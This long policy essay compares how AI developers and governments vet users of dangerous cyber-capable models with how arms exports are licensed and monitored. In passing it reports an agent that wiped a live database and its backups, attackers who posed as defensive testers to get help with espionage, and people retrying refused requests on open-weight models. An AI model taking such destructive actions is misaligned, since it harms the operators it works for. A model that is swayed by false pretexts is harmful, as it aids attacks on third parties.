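All these controls work only if the supplier can comply with them. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a licence requirement cannot recall them. US rules generally exempt published technology, partly for this reason. The Chinese proposal also excludes technology that is already public. Because the ministry wants to encourage open-source development, the proposal would give companies an automatic licence to publish AI technology, approved more or less on application. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai had a new model available for download while the ministry was still collecting comments on its list.

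A decision to permit publication therefore applies to every future operator, including the least competent. McGuire said he didn't see how the US government could allow an open-weight model as capable as Mythos if the government took its own reasoning in June seriously. He guessed that such a model might be about eight months away. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) think that US export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI. Controls may delay it more than they think, but a US licence requirement cannot stop a foreign developer from giving away a model it trained itself.

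Weapons are easier to control after export than AI models because they wear out. A country that buys fighter jets needs spare parts and ammunition for decades, and the supplier can stop sending them if the buyer proves dangerous. Schneider pointed out that a government also knows a jet's speed, range and weapons years before it decides who may buy it, whereas people discover much of what an AI model can do only after it is in wide use. Careless operators may already be running an open-weight model when someone discovers a dangerous weakness in it.

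Chips are the only thing that users of published models still need. The November rule lets the US government refuse hardware to a foreign data centre that would run these models for Chinese companies on a large scale. But its threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, and a person who runs one agent at home might need only a single graphics card.

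## Can developers choose who gets their most dangerous models?

A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can control who uses it by vetting customers itself, without a government licence system. Anthropic and OpenAI did this in 2026 for models that are very good at finding weaknesses in software. This practice, usually called trusted access, means releasing a model, or a less restricted version of it, only to vetted users.

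Developers vet users of these models because a model that finds a flaw in a program can help the owner fix it or help an attacker exploit it. They designed the checks mainly to keep criminals out, but an honest customer can also do damage by mistake. A hospital technician who lets the model test the live network instead of a copy could shut down equipment that patients need. One who mistypes an address could attack a stranger's computers.

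### From application to revocation

OpenAI has published more detail than Anthropic about how its programme works. The programme began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now part of Daybreak, a set of security products launched in May 2026. OpenAI's ordinary models refuse many requests about cyberattacks, partly because a model cannot verify whether the person asking owns the system. Approved customers get fewer refusals from the same model, or access to a specialised model for security work.

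A water company that applies for Daybreak first fills in a form, and an outside firm, Persona, verifies the business, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. OpenAI then checks whether the company is eligible and suitable. It can approve the company for Daybreak Blue, which covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software and checking repairs, or for Daybreak Red, which adds advanced security assessments and research into new flaws. Individuals can apply only for Blue. They need a government identity document, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, as well as a paid account and a physical security key.

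Security requirements rise with the model's abilities. Red customers must use a central login system for their staff. The most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval and by default accepts program requests only from network addresses on an agreed list.

After OpenAI approves the water company, the setting that reduces refusals stays off until an administrator turns it on for particular employees or projects. OpenAI tells new customers to begin with a narrow task, name who will run it and who will review it, and keep people involved in any important finding or repair.

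OpenAI can also end the arrangement. The terms on the Albanian version of its application page, *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, allow it to suspend a customer at its sole discretion and without a refund. OpenAI has already removed access from some individual Blue users because of a technical fault in its verification process, and it told them to apply again. OpenAI could correct that fault from its own offices, which is easier than recovering missiles delivered after a similar mistake, because the government that supplied them has to ask for them back.

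### Project Glasswing

Anthropic chose the first customers for Claude Mythos Preview instead of taking applications from the public. On 7 April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to the model for defensive work. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, but its skill at programming made it unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

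On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic chose them because a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

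That estimate is a good guide to who most needs an early warning about flaws but a poor guide to who can use the model safely. It favours operators whose mistakes would also do the most harm, since a botched test at a power company could cut off the same homes as an attack. The partners were still probably more competent than Anthropic's average customer, because large infrastructure companies usually employ security specialists.

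### Reputation, size, security and skill

The two programmes differ greatly in size. In April, OpenAI was expanding Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Glasswing had about 200 member firms in early June and was open only by invitation. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes OpenAI's approach as more open but still carefully gated.

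| | Project Glasswing | Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| How to join | Invitation from Anthropic | Application to OpenAI |
| Published criteria | Harm that an attack on the partner could cause; unspecified security requirements | Identity, risk, intended use, ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly |
| Published evidence of safety skill | None | A possible question about "cybersecurity capabilities" |

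OpenAI comes closest to asking about safety skill. It says reviewers may ask applicants about their organisation and its cybersecurity capabilities, but it does not publish what counts as a good answer. A company could reply with the size of its security team, its certificates or its record in past emergencies, and a reviewer would learn quite different things from each.

The other checks address dangers other than incompetence. Identity checks catch impostors, and security keys make accounts harder to steal. A company with a good name, an honest purpose and well-protected accounts could pass all of them even if its engineers routinely tested new tools on live systems. OpenAI's guide also includes a trial request that customers can send to confirm that their access works. A reply from the model shows that the account is set up correctly, but not whether the staff can use the reply safely.

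OpenAI or Anthropic could test safety skill directly by giving applicants a dummy network with a few planted faults and watching how they use the model on it. Reviewers could see whether applicants kept the model away from off-limits systems, noticed a false alarm and stopped a test that was going wrong. Testing thousands of individuals this way would be expensive, but the companies could afford it for a few hundred organisations that want the strongest models. Neither company has announced such a test.

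OpenAI also offers managed services for organisations that lack the skill to operate the model themselves. Its *Daybreak Defense Network* describes an arrangement in which trained staff from a security company operate the model and the customer receives only the results. This resembles Russia's decision in 2014 to send a crew with the Buk launcher, and it has the same weakness. A hired specialist knows how to run the model but may not know which servers a hospital needs to keep running, so the customer still has to supply that information.

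Outsiders can also get access through an approved organisation, without passing any check of their skill or anything else. Press reports have described outsiders who reached a restricted model through a contractor. If the reports are right, this was diversion, and nobody needed to deceive the people who did the vetting. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to share their credentials with third parties and require them to report suspected misuse immediately, but customers can report only what they notice.

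### More flaws than people could fix

Finding a flaw makes people safer only after someone confirms it, writes and releases a fix, and users install it. Anthropic's partners reported finding more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks of Glasswing. Some of the largest partners seem to have kept up. According to Anthropic, one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic did not report how many of the partners' flaws remained unfixed, so these examples may be the best ones.

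The figures for open-source software are much more detailed. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on a few volunteers, and privately reported flaws to the people who maintain each project. Openwall (2026) quotes the totals from May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
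| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share of patched flaws doubled. Maintainers fixed 532 more flaws in a little over five months, or about 100 a month. At that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the existing backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The pace may well increase, since many reports were recent and repairs take time. The two columns are not quite comparable, because Anthropic removed many duplicates from the November totals, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

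There was also a backlog of possible flaws waiting to be reported. By November the models had found 37,966. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% as real, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route. Anthropic sent another 3,225 directly, without the independent check, in some cases because maintainers asked for them. It says human review is the bottleneck in the whole process.

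Writing for the security company VulnCheck about five months into Glasswing, Garrity (2026) reached a harsher verdict in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. In Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings, Garrity counted 202 flaws marked as fixed and 2,096 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 9%. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws at the time, more than twice as many. Garrity suspects that nobody checks the ledger carefully, but fixes may also appear there later because Anthropic withholds the details of a flaw for a set period. By either count, maintainers had not fixed the great majority of the reported flaws.

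Some of the unfixed flaws may matter little. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity also mentions that only one of five findings reported in curl, a widely used program, turned out to be a real vulnerability. A maintainer with a few free hours a week has to spend them working out which reports deserve attention.

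An unfixed flaw that stays secret is no more dangerous than before Anthropic found it. The danger grows if the report leaks or someone else finds the same flaw. Garrity found that maintainers had already patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that other people do find the same flaws.

Anthropic had vetted the organisations that used the model, but much of the work fell to maintainers it had not vetted, who had no say in how fast the discoveries arrived. Both developers have begun to help. Anthropic says it adjusts its contact with maintainers according to how many reports they already have, and OpenAI founded Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits to help open-source projects turn findings into fixes. ITPro reported that more than 30 projects had joined by June, which is a useful start, but Anthropic alone had reported flaws to 680 projects.

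### The White House and the guest list

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own users until June 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that participation was voluntary and that release did not depend on the government's approval.

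The directive against Anthropic's newest models came ten days later, and on 26 June OpenAI announced that it would limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that only customers approved by the administration could use it. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. It complied but said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. In early July the administration agreed to a general release.

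In mid-July CNBC reported that the Trump administration had begun to dictate which organisations could use the latest models. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reproduces the report, which relies on two unnamed people. One of them said that future releases to selected partners would need explicit government approval. That week the White House had launched Gold Eagle, a programme to work with private companies on finding and fixing software flaws, and a source said the programme would put the White House in charge of approving access. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said the companies decide their timing and scope.

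Both accounts could be true in a sense. The executive order gives officials no power to approve customers, but a company that had just seen Anthropic lose two products for over two weeks would probably treat an official request as an instruction.

In August the administration finished a framework for reviewing models but did not publish it. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covered only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps, and did not clearly define the abilities or risks that would bring a model within its scope. They also could not tell which "trusted partners" would get early access or whether foreign governments could qualify. The text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Companies were by then eager to become trusted partners, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White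 House’s AI Whitelist* describes widespread uncertainty outside the administration about how the programme worked.

Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British government testers until US systems were secure (Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). The request, like the June directive, affected people whose job is to find a model's faults.

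By late November OpenAI was describing Daybreak as a programme in which it reviews applications itself, and it did not mention government approval. The companies therefore seem to decide on ordinary applications, while the administration has a say in who gets the newest models before general release. There is no public information on how often the administration uses that influence or whether it has ever asked about a partner's skill in safety.

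### Objections to choosing customers this way

One complaint is that private AI developers are deciding which companies get an advantage over their competitors. Glasswing's launch partners included some of the richest companies in the world, and several of them, such as Amazon and Google, are also investors in Anthropic. They got a model that was excellent at programming in general, while their smaller competitors did not. Anthropic can answer that these companies maintain software that billions of people rely on, so a repair by Microsoft or Apple protects their customers too. This is a good reason to give them first access to a tool for finding flaws, but a weaker reason to let them use the model for other work, and Anthropic limited the partners to defensive purposes.

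The secrecy of the criteria is harder to defend. Developers can justify keeping the details of fraud checks secret, because publishing them would help impostors prepare. But preparing for a published test of safety skill would make applicants safer operators. For example, an applicant might restore a backup because they know reviewers will ask about it. OpenAI also does not have to explain its refusals, and its support staff cannot override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it.

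Secret government rules give large companies a further advantage. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the companies that previewed the White House framework are the big ones, and that open-source developers were largely left out. A coalition of groups from the left and right wants the administration to publish the framework.

Small organisations and poorer countries have reason to complain about access itself. Only about 15 countries have more than 100 million people, so a national power company in Portugal or Ghana could not affect 100 million people through its own customers. Anthropic did not treat that number as a strict minimum, but preferring organisations that affect more people puts small countries at a disadvantage. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions, which OpenAI attributes to its identity-verification and eligibility requirements.

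Developers have tried to spread the benefits without giving everyone the model. Glasswing partners at first had to keep their findings within the programme, partly because they feared becoming targets. Quartz reports that in May, after members of Congress and others objected, Anthropic allowed partners to share findings, tools and code with outsiders. US banks in the programme were already passing findings to community banks that had no access. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to apply for subsidised use.

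For an organisation with no security staff, a reported flaw with a tested fix is probably more useful than access to the model, and it carries less risk of an accident. But a small company with excellent engineers loses out under either arrangement and still depends on larger companies being willing to share. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. Moving from 200 partners to 200,000 would require much faster vetting, which would probably rely even more on documents and reputation.

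The last objection is that a government could abuse its power over access. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that a president could secretly admit one political party's organisation to the list and exclude the other's before an election, or withhold a model from a competitor of a company in which he has invested. It presents both scenarios as hypothetical. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that decisions about access are moving out of open politics and into national security, where they are harder for outsiders to examine.

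While a model is too dangerous for general release, someone has to decide who can use it, though the decision may not matter for long. GPT-5.6 was available to everyone within weeks, and in July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the leading American models. Even so, a few weeks' head start could be valuable in finance or an election campaign, and each new model requires another list of approved users.

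### How governments choose arms customers

Governments also choose who gets advanced weapons, often for political reasons and with commercial interests at stake. In the United States, however, the president has to notify Congress before a major arms sale, and the notice normally identifies the buyer, the weapons and the estimated price. Congress can then pass a resolution to stop the sale. In 2019 it passed resolutions to stop sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but President Trump vetoed them and the sales went ahead.

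This notice gives Congress little power to block a planned sale, but it makes the sale public while there is still time to object. Members of Congress, journalists and the buyer's neighbours can ask whether the buyer's forces can tell an airliner from a bomber. There is no similar notice for frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily named some of their partners, but neither has to justify its choices to a legislature, and the White House has not published a list of the partners it considers trusted.

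The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. It wants Congress to attach conditions, including compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. These would make favouritism easier to discover, but would not on their own make competence a criterion for access. Congress reviews arms sales under similar rules, for example, and seldom asks how well the buyer's crews are trained. A law could go further and require whoever chooses the partners to publish what evidence of safety skill each one had to provide.

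## Can a supplier see how its product is used after delivery?

A supplier that vets a customer learns only what the customer is like at the time. A year later, a careful engineer may have left, or a military unit trained to use a weapon may have passed it to an untrained one. Some arms suppliers therefore carry out end-use monitoring, checking after delivery that the buyer still has the goods and uses them as agreed. The United States, the world's largest arms supplier, has three such programmes, and its auditors have written extensively about the programmes' failings.

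### Three American programmes

A foreign government that receives weapons from the US government agrees to use them only for authorised purposes, keep them secure and not transfer them without permission. The Defense Department checks compliance through its Golden Sentry programme. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers weapons that American companies sell abroad under State Department licences, and does some of its checks before the department grants the licence. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that licenses dual-use goods, checks exports of those goods and, since 2020, has also checked exports of most firearms that are not fully automatic.

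The last two programmes examine only a small part of the trade. The State Department began Blue Lantern checks on just over 390 licences and applications in fiscal year 2025, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries that year, all but 54 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

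### What an inspector can see

Golden Sentry's inspectors are mostly military cooperation staff at US embassies. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, reports that each embassy's staff must check ordinary equipment at least once every three months, and that they usually do so while visiting a base for another reason. One officer noticed markings on American vehicles that suggested the host country's army had passed them to a unit without permission.

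The inspectors check missiles, night-vision devices and other sensitive items more closely. Once a year they compare serial numbers with their records and examine the building where the buyer keeps the items. One inspector told GAO that he always looked at the seals on missile containers and, if a seal was broken, checked the missile for signs of tampering. Another discovered during an inventory that some night-vision devices were missing.

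An inventory can show that a missile is missing, but not whether its crew can tell an airliner from a bomber. A launcher can pass inspection with an incompetent crew, provided the serial number matches and the door has the right lock. An inventory can also miss deliberate misuse, because the misused equipment may still be accounted for. The US gave Guatemala 220 jeeps between 2013 and 2018 to fight crime, and Air Force Times (2022) reported that seven American-supplied jeeps were allegedly part of an attempt to intimidate US embassy officials in August 2018.

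GAO's *Northern Triangle*, the audit that followed up the Guatemalan case, concluded that the Defense Department had not designed Golden Sentry to identify misuse. The department has said that watching how foreign forces use their weapons is "not feasible". Its reasons, quoted in a senators' letter on Vote Smart, are that there are too many weapons, too few staff, no access to the fighting and too much danger. These are good reasons, and a larger budget would remove only the shortage of staff.

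Officials learn about some misuse by other means. GAO found that news reports or social media had alerted them to 12 of the 158 possible violations in the Defense Department's records, and that buyers had reported 15. In 2023 the State Department also introduced a procedure for handling reports that a foreign force may have harmed civilians with American weapons. Officials are supposed to establish whether an American weapon was involved, consider the implications and decide how to respond. This procedure is more relevant to accidents than any inventory, because a badly trained crew is likely to be noticed when it hits civilians. But it starts only after someone has been hurt and the harm has been reported.

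### How to read the Blue Lantern results

The State Department closed more than 350 Blue Lantern cases in fiscal 2025 and judged 27% of them unfavourable, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report. The share of all American arms exports that go wrong should be much lower, because the department uses a watch list of about 295,000 people and organisations to pick out deals that may need checking.

Suppose, with invented figures, that State approves 10,000 deals and checks the 500 most suspicious. If 27% of those are bad, but only 1% of the other 9,500 are, the true share is

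(0.27 × 500 + 0.01 × 9,500) ÷ 10,000 = 2.3%

Changes from year to year are just as hard to interpret. The share of closed cases that were unfavourable fell from more than a third in fiscal 2024, but State also began about a third more checks in 2025. If the extra checks covered less suspicious deals, the share would fall even if buyers behaved as before. Regional figures are even less reliable. The unfavourable rate in South and Central Asia rose from 16.7% to 50%, but State began only about 16 checks there, so a few cases could account for the change.

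| Reason for an unfavourable result, fiscal 2025 | Cases |
|---|---|
| The foreign party refused to cooperate | 55 |
| Damaging information, or an unreliable foreign party | 29 |
| State could not confirm the order or the delivery | 20 |
| State could not confirm that the foreign party existed | 9 |
| No secure storage | 5 |

The reasons add up to more than the number of unfavourable cases, presumably because some cases had several. They mostly concern honesty and identity. Only insecure storage, the rarest reason, is clearly about how well a buyer looks after what it has, and a buyer that stores a product securely may still have nobody who can use it safely.

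### Suspicions that nobody resolved

Monitoring prevents accidents only if somebody acts on what the inspectors find. GAO examined how the State Department handled possible violations that the Defense Department had told it about, mostly between 2019 and 2024. State had reported three violations to Congress since January 2019. For most of the others, it could not show that anybody had decided whether the law required it to notify Congress.

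In February 2025, 53 of the 158 incidents in the Defense Department's records were still open, and State had known about 23 of those for more than three years. For 76 of the 158, the records contained nothing about what State had done or concluded. In one case, an adversary had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile. The records listed the missile's serial number and showed the case as closed, but the official responsible told GAO that he had not investigated it. Another official could not remember a report that a terrorist organisation had acquired an American military vehicle.

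GAO studied 12 incidents more closely and found that the US had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries concerned while the incidents were under investigation. Some of the suspicions may have been unfounded, so the sales were not necessarily wrong. But before a new sale, embassy staff are supposed to assess whether the buyer can use the weapon as intended, and they can hardly do that well if nobody tells them how the last investigation ended.

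The 158 incidents are a poor measure of how often buyers break the rules. The State Department had never defined what embassies should report, so one embassy might report a missing lock while another just asked the buyer to fit one and didn't report it. A Defense Department official said that inspectors might not report badly stored night-vision devices, to avoid upsetting relations with the host country. State Department staff also disagreed about what counted as a violation. One official thought that losing a weapon in combat through carelessness could be one. Apart from cases like that, the system records almost nothing about buyers' incompetence.

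State accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, including written guidance and deadlines for investigations. Even if it carries them out, they will not cover much of the US arms trade. John Lindsay-Poland, who coordinates the campaign group Stop US Arms to Mexico, pointed out in The Intercept's *The State Department Isn’t Telling Congress When U.S. Weapons Fall Into the* (2025) that the audit leaves out commercial sales, which he said make up the bulk of US arms exports.

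### Too few inspectors, and wars

BIS has its own specialists abroad, called export control officers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) counted 11 of these posts in October 2024. No officer covered 26 of the 36 countries where the US government thought firearms were most likely to be diverted or misused. For those countries, BIS sent agents for about two weeks, usually between May and September, or asked diplomats to help. Some of those diplomats worked for the agency that promotes American exports, so the same person could help a gun dealer find an American supplier and later have to decide whether the dealer was trustworthy.

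The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had no training course for new inspectors, called export control officers, and its instructions for them dated from 2016. BIS told GAO that most had enough experience from earlier police or investigative work. That experience may be enough for catching smugglers, but it probably prepares them better to recognise a false address than a badly run laboratory. BIS officials have since reported a large increase in enforcement staff. They also repealed the restrictions on firearms exports to the 36 high-risk countries, so control of those exports now depends more on checks after delivery.

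War makes inspections harder just when weapons are in heavy use. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025) examined how the Pentagon tracked sensitive American items in Israel. By November 2024, 44% of the items available for inspection had up-to-date inspections, compared with 69% before the war that began in October 2023, according to the Dayton Daily News. Inspections of the other 56% were more than 30 days late. The Jerusalem Post attributes the decline to travel restrictions, a shortage of staff and the fighting, and notes that incomplete monitoring does not mean that Israel misused anything.

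Noury (2025) quotes the auditors' fear that adversaries might obtain the items and learn how the technology works. Even if every inspection had been on time, the records would have shown only where the items were. Checking whether Israeli crews had used them carefully would have required other evidence, such as targeting records, which a buyer at war is unlikely to hand over.

Monitoring went better in Ukraine, where the share of sensitive items with overdue inventories fell from 60% in June 2023 to 12% in May 2024, partly because Ukrainian forces did some of the counting and reported the results themselves (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2024). The US has allowed this self-reporting in war zones since 2022. It works if the buyer is honest and well organised, and Ukraine had a strong incentive to be both because it wanted more weapons. A buyer that loses track of its missiles may also count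 them badly.

### What the supplier of a hosted model can see

The supplier of a hosted AI model can record each request and reply, the account it came from and every command an agent sends to its software. It can search these records for patterns across millions of users and end a customer's access within seconds. A missile maker would have similar oversight only if its missiles transmitted a record of every launch and could not fire without the factory's approval. In one case, the State Department took 30 weeks to confirm an unauthorised transfer of vehicles and notify Congress.

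In the PocketOS deletion, for example, the coding tool Cursor sent Anthropic's model the text it needed to choose each step, so a complete log would have covered everything up to the final command. An investigator could have used that log to reconstruct the accident almost line by line, which nobody could do for the actions of the crew that shot down flight MH17.

But Anthropic could not have told from the log that the command would wipe the live database and its backups, because only Railway, the host, had the records to show that. Anthropic would have seen a command that programmers send every day, often for good reasons. To recognise it as dangerous, somebody would have had to combine records from at least two companies before the agent acted.

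### Where the supplier's view ends

The same difficulty affects any answer that a person uses elsewhere. A supplier can see that its model calculated a dose or wrote a program for a pump, but not whether the result was used in a classroom exercise or a hospital. Users can also lie about the setting. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, the attackers told its model that they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were running defensive tests.

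Some customers arrange for the supplier to see less of how they use its product. In 2025 OpenAI normally kept the requests businesses sent through its programming interface (API) for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but approved customers could arrange for it to keep none. Under such an agreement, the supplier can still check each request automatically while answering it, but it cannot look back after an accident to find out what happened, or notice a pattern that emerges only over several weeks. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want these agreements, but their accidents would also be among the most serious.

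Many other customers reach models through a cloud platform or through another company's product, such as Cursor, so the developer may not know who the final user is. In 2025 Amazon told customers of Bedrock, its service for using other companies' models, that the models' developers would not see their requests. Amazon could watch for careless use itself, but a developer studying how its model fails would lack some of the evidence.

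#### Resold access

Illegal resellers are harder to deal with. They open accounts, sometimes with false details or stolen payment cards, or obtain other people's access keys, and then sell that access to others. The developer sees one customer where there may be hundreds. It can close the account, but the reseller can open another. A warning about dangerous settings would go to the reseller, who has little reason to pass it on.

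*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026 by three officials of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns of "a marked rise" since September in attacks carried out with AI. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes the officials' explanation that attackers combine automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The warning concerns criminals and spies, and it does not give the share of attacks that used resold access. However, an honest but unskilled operator can also buy from a reseller, perhaps because it is cheaper or because the developer doesn't serve their country.

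Exposed OpenClaw installations may have been a source of such access, since a thief could have sold the keys stored in them. An owner whose only mistake was leaving a panel open would then appear in the developer's records as the source of a stranger's requests.

The targets of an attack may notice activity that the developer can't see. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's view that current hacking software is noisy and so easy to detect, though later versions may be stealthier. An agent that tests the wrong company's network by mistake would probably be noisy too. The company could then complain to whoever hosts the agent, much as reports of civilian harm reach the State Department.

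#### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model cannot see how it is used on other people's machines. It might learn of an accident from the news or a complaint. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that open-weight models were approaching the leading companies' models in cyberattacks, which gave attackers more choice outside monitored services. At a conference in November, Eric Loui of the security firm CrowdStrike said that if an older open model refuses a request, the attacker can start a new session and try again. The supplier of a hosted model could notice repeated attempts, but no supplier monitors those made on a private computer.

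| How the operator gets the model | What the developer can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Direct account | Requests, replies and the agent's commands | Warn, restrict or cut off the operator |
| Account with no retention | Each request while answering it | Block a request, but not study it later |
| Lawful reseller or cloud platform | Whatever the contract allows | Ask the middleman to act |
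| Illegal reseller | Many people's requests under one account | Close the account |
| Open-weight copy | Nothing | Publish advice |

### Does anyone look for incompetence?

Suppliers' publications about monitoring mostly deal with abuse. Anthropic, for example, studied people who had used its models for cyberattacks and gave them risk scores. The techniques people asked about distinguished the most dangerous users, but the product they used to reach the model did not. Anthropic expects requests to become less informative and the software an attacker builds around the model to matter more, because that software lets the model carry out a whole attack by itself.

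An operator's requests are a poor guide to its competence, because careless and careful operators ask for the same things, such as removing duplicates from a customer list. The software around the model is a much more promising guide. It determines what an agent may do without asking for approval, which accounts it can reach and whether it works on a copy of the data, and operating an agent safely is largely a matter of getting these choices right. The supplier can see some of these choices in the agent's instructions and its list of available tools.

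A supplier looking for accident-prone operators could watch for several signs:

- an agent with permission to delete data in a live system, and no sign of a backup
- passwords or access keys pasted into a conversation
- an agent that repeats a failing step for hours, like the one that used two million tokens while its owner slept
- a question about recovering lost files soon after the same account's agent has deleted some

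Requests for help after a deletion would also let a supplier estimate how often accidents happen. It could divide the number of deletions that led to a request by the total number its agents made. This would give a rough accident rate, which news reports can't provide. The rate would miss people who never noticed the loss or who asked for help elsewhere.

Other apparent signs of carelessness are misleading. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, apparently because they had switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. A monitor that treated automatic approval as a sign of incompetence would therefore flag many of the most experienced users, although experience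 doesn't guarantee safe use.

False alarms also limit what a supplier can do with any of these signs. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents delete something a million times a month and that 1,000 of these deletions are mistakes. A monitor that catches 90% of the mistakes and wrongly flags 1% of the other deletions would raise 900 real alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be real. The supplier could not reasonably cut off every flagged customer, but asking each of them whether they have a backup would take a few seconds and might prevent hundreds of accidents.

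Suppliers have less reason to look for incompetent use than for abuse. A customer who attacks a power station with a company's model embroils the company in scandal, while one who accidentally deletes their own invoices usually blames themselves or the agent and keeps paying. A supplier that knew a customer was likely to have an accident and did nothing might also be easier to sue than one that had never looked. Insurers or regulators could change these incentives, for instance by asking suppliers how many harmful deletions they detect.

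### The objection to being watched

People tell AI models about their illnesses, their legal troubles and their employers' secrets. If a supplier records more of these conversations to prevent accidents, thieves can steal more and courts can demand more. In May 2025 a federal court hearing a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted. Until the requirement to keep new conversations ended that September, OpenAI could not honour its usual promise to erase deleted ones, although the users had no part in the dispute.

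Monitoring users for incompetence could be more intrusive than monitoring them for abuse. A supplier screening for cyberattacks can ignore most conversations about accounting, but to judge whether an accountant uses an agent safely, it would need to know which files matter, where the backups are and who checks the results. Employers and insurers might ask for the findings. People who expected to be marked as incompetent might also stop asking the basic questions that would make them safer.

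Arms buyers also dislike being monitored. Refusal to cooperate was the most common reason for an unfavourable Blue Lantern result, and some governments have kept American inspectors out of their weapons stores. But a government that wants fighter jets has few suppliers to choose from, and most of them attach conditions. An AI customer who objects to monitoring can install an open-weight model the same day and use it without any supplier monitoring.

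Suppliers can monitor use in ways that intrude less on users' privacy. In 2024 Anthropic described a system called Clio, in which a model summarises conversations, removes private details and groups similar ones, so that staff see descriptions of groups rather than what an individual wrote. Clio is well suited to discovering that many people's agents are deleting files by mistake, but it can't be used to warn a particular person because it is designed to hide who that person is.

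However, the supplier's software could warn operators without a person reading their activity. It could check a command, ask the operator about a backup and keep no record of the answer. This would be useless against a criminal, who would lie, but a careless operator generally wants to avoid an accident. Suppliers could therefore offer optional accident monitoring and send the results only to the customer. The customers who most need it might not choose it, which is an argument for having it on by default and letting them turn it off.

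### Checks by cloud providers

Few people own the hardware to run the largest open-weight models, so many rent it from a cloud provider. The provider knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, even if it never reads the model's output. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that providers verify the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of computing power, keep records of them and report high-risk cases to the government. They modelled the scheme on the "know your customer" rules that require banks to identify their customers.

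In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a related rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could be useful for cyberattacks. The department had not adopted the rule when the Biden administration left office a year later. The department's November 2026 rule covers some of the same customers through chip licences.

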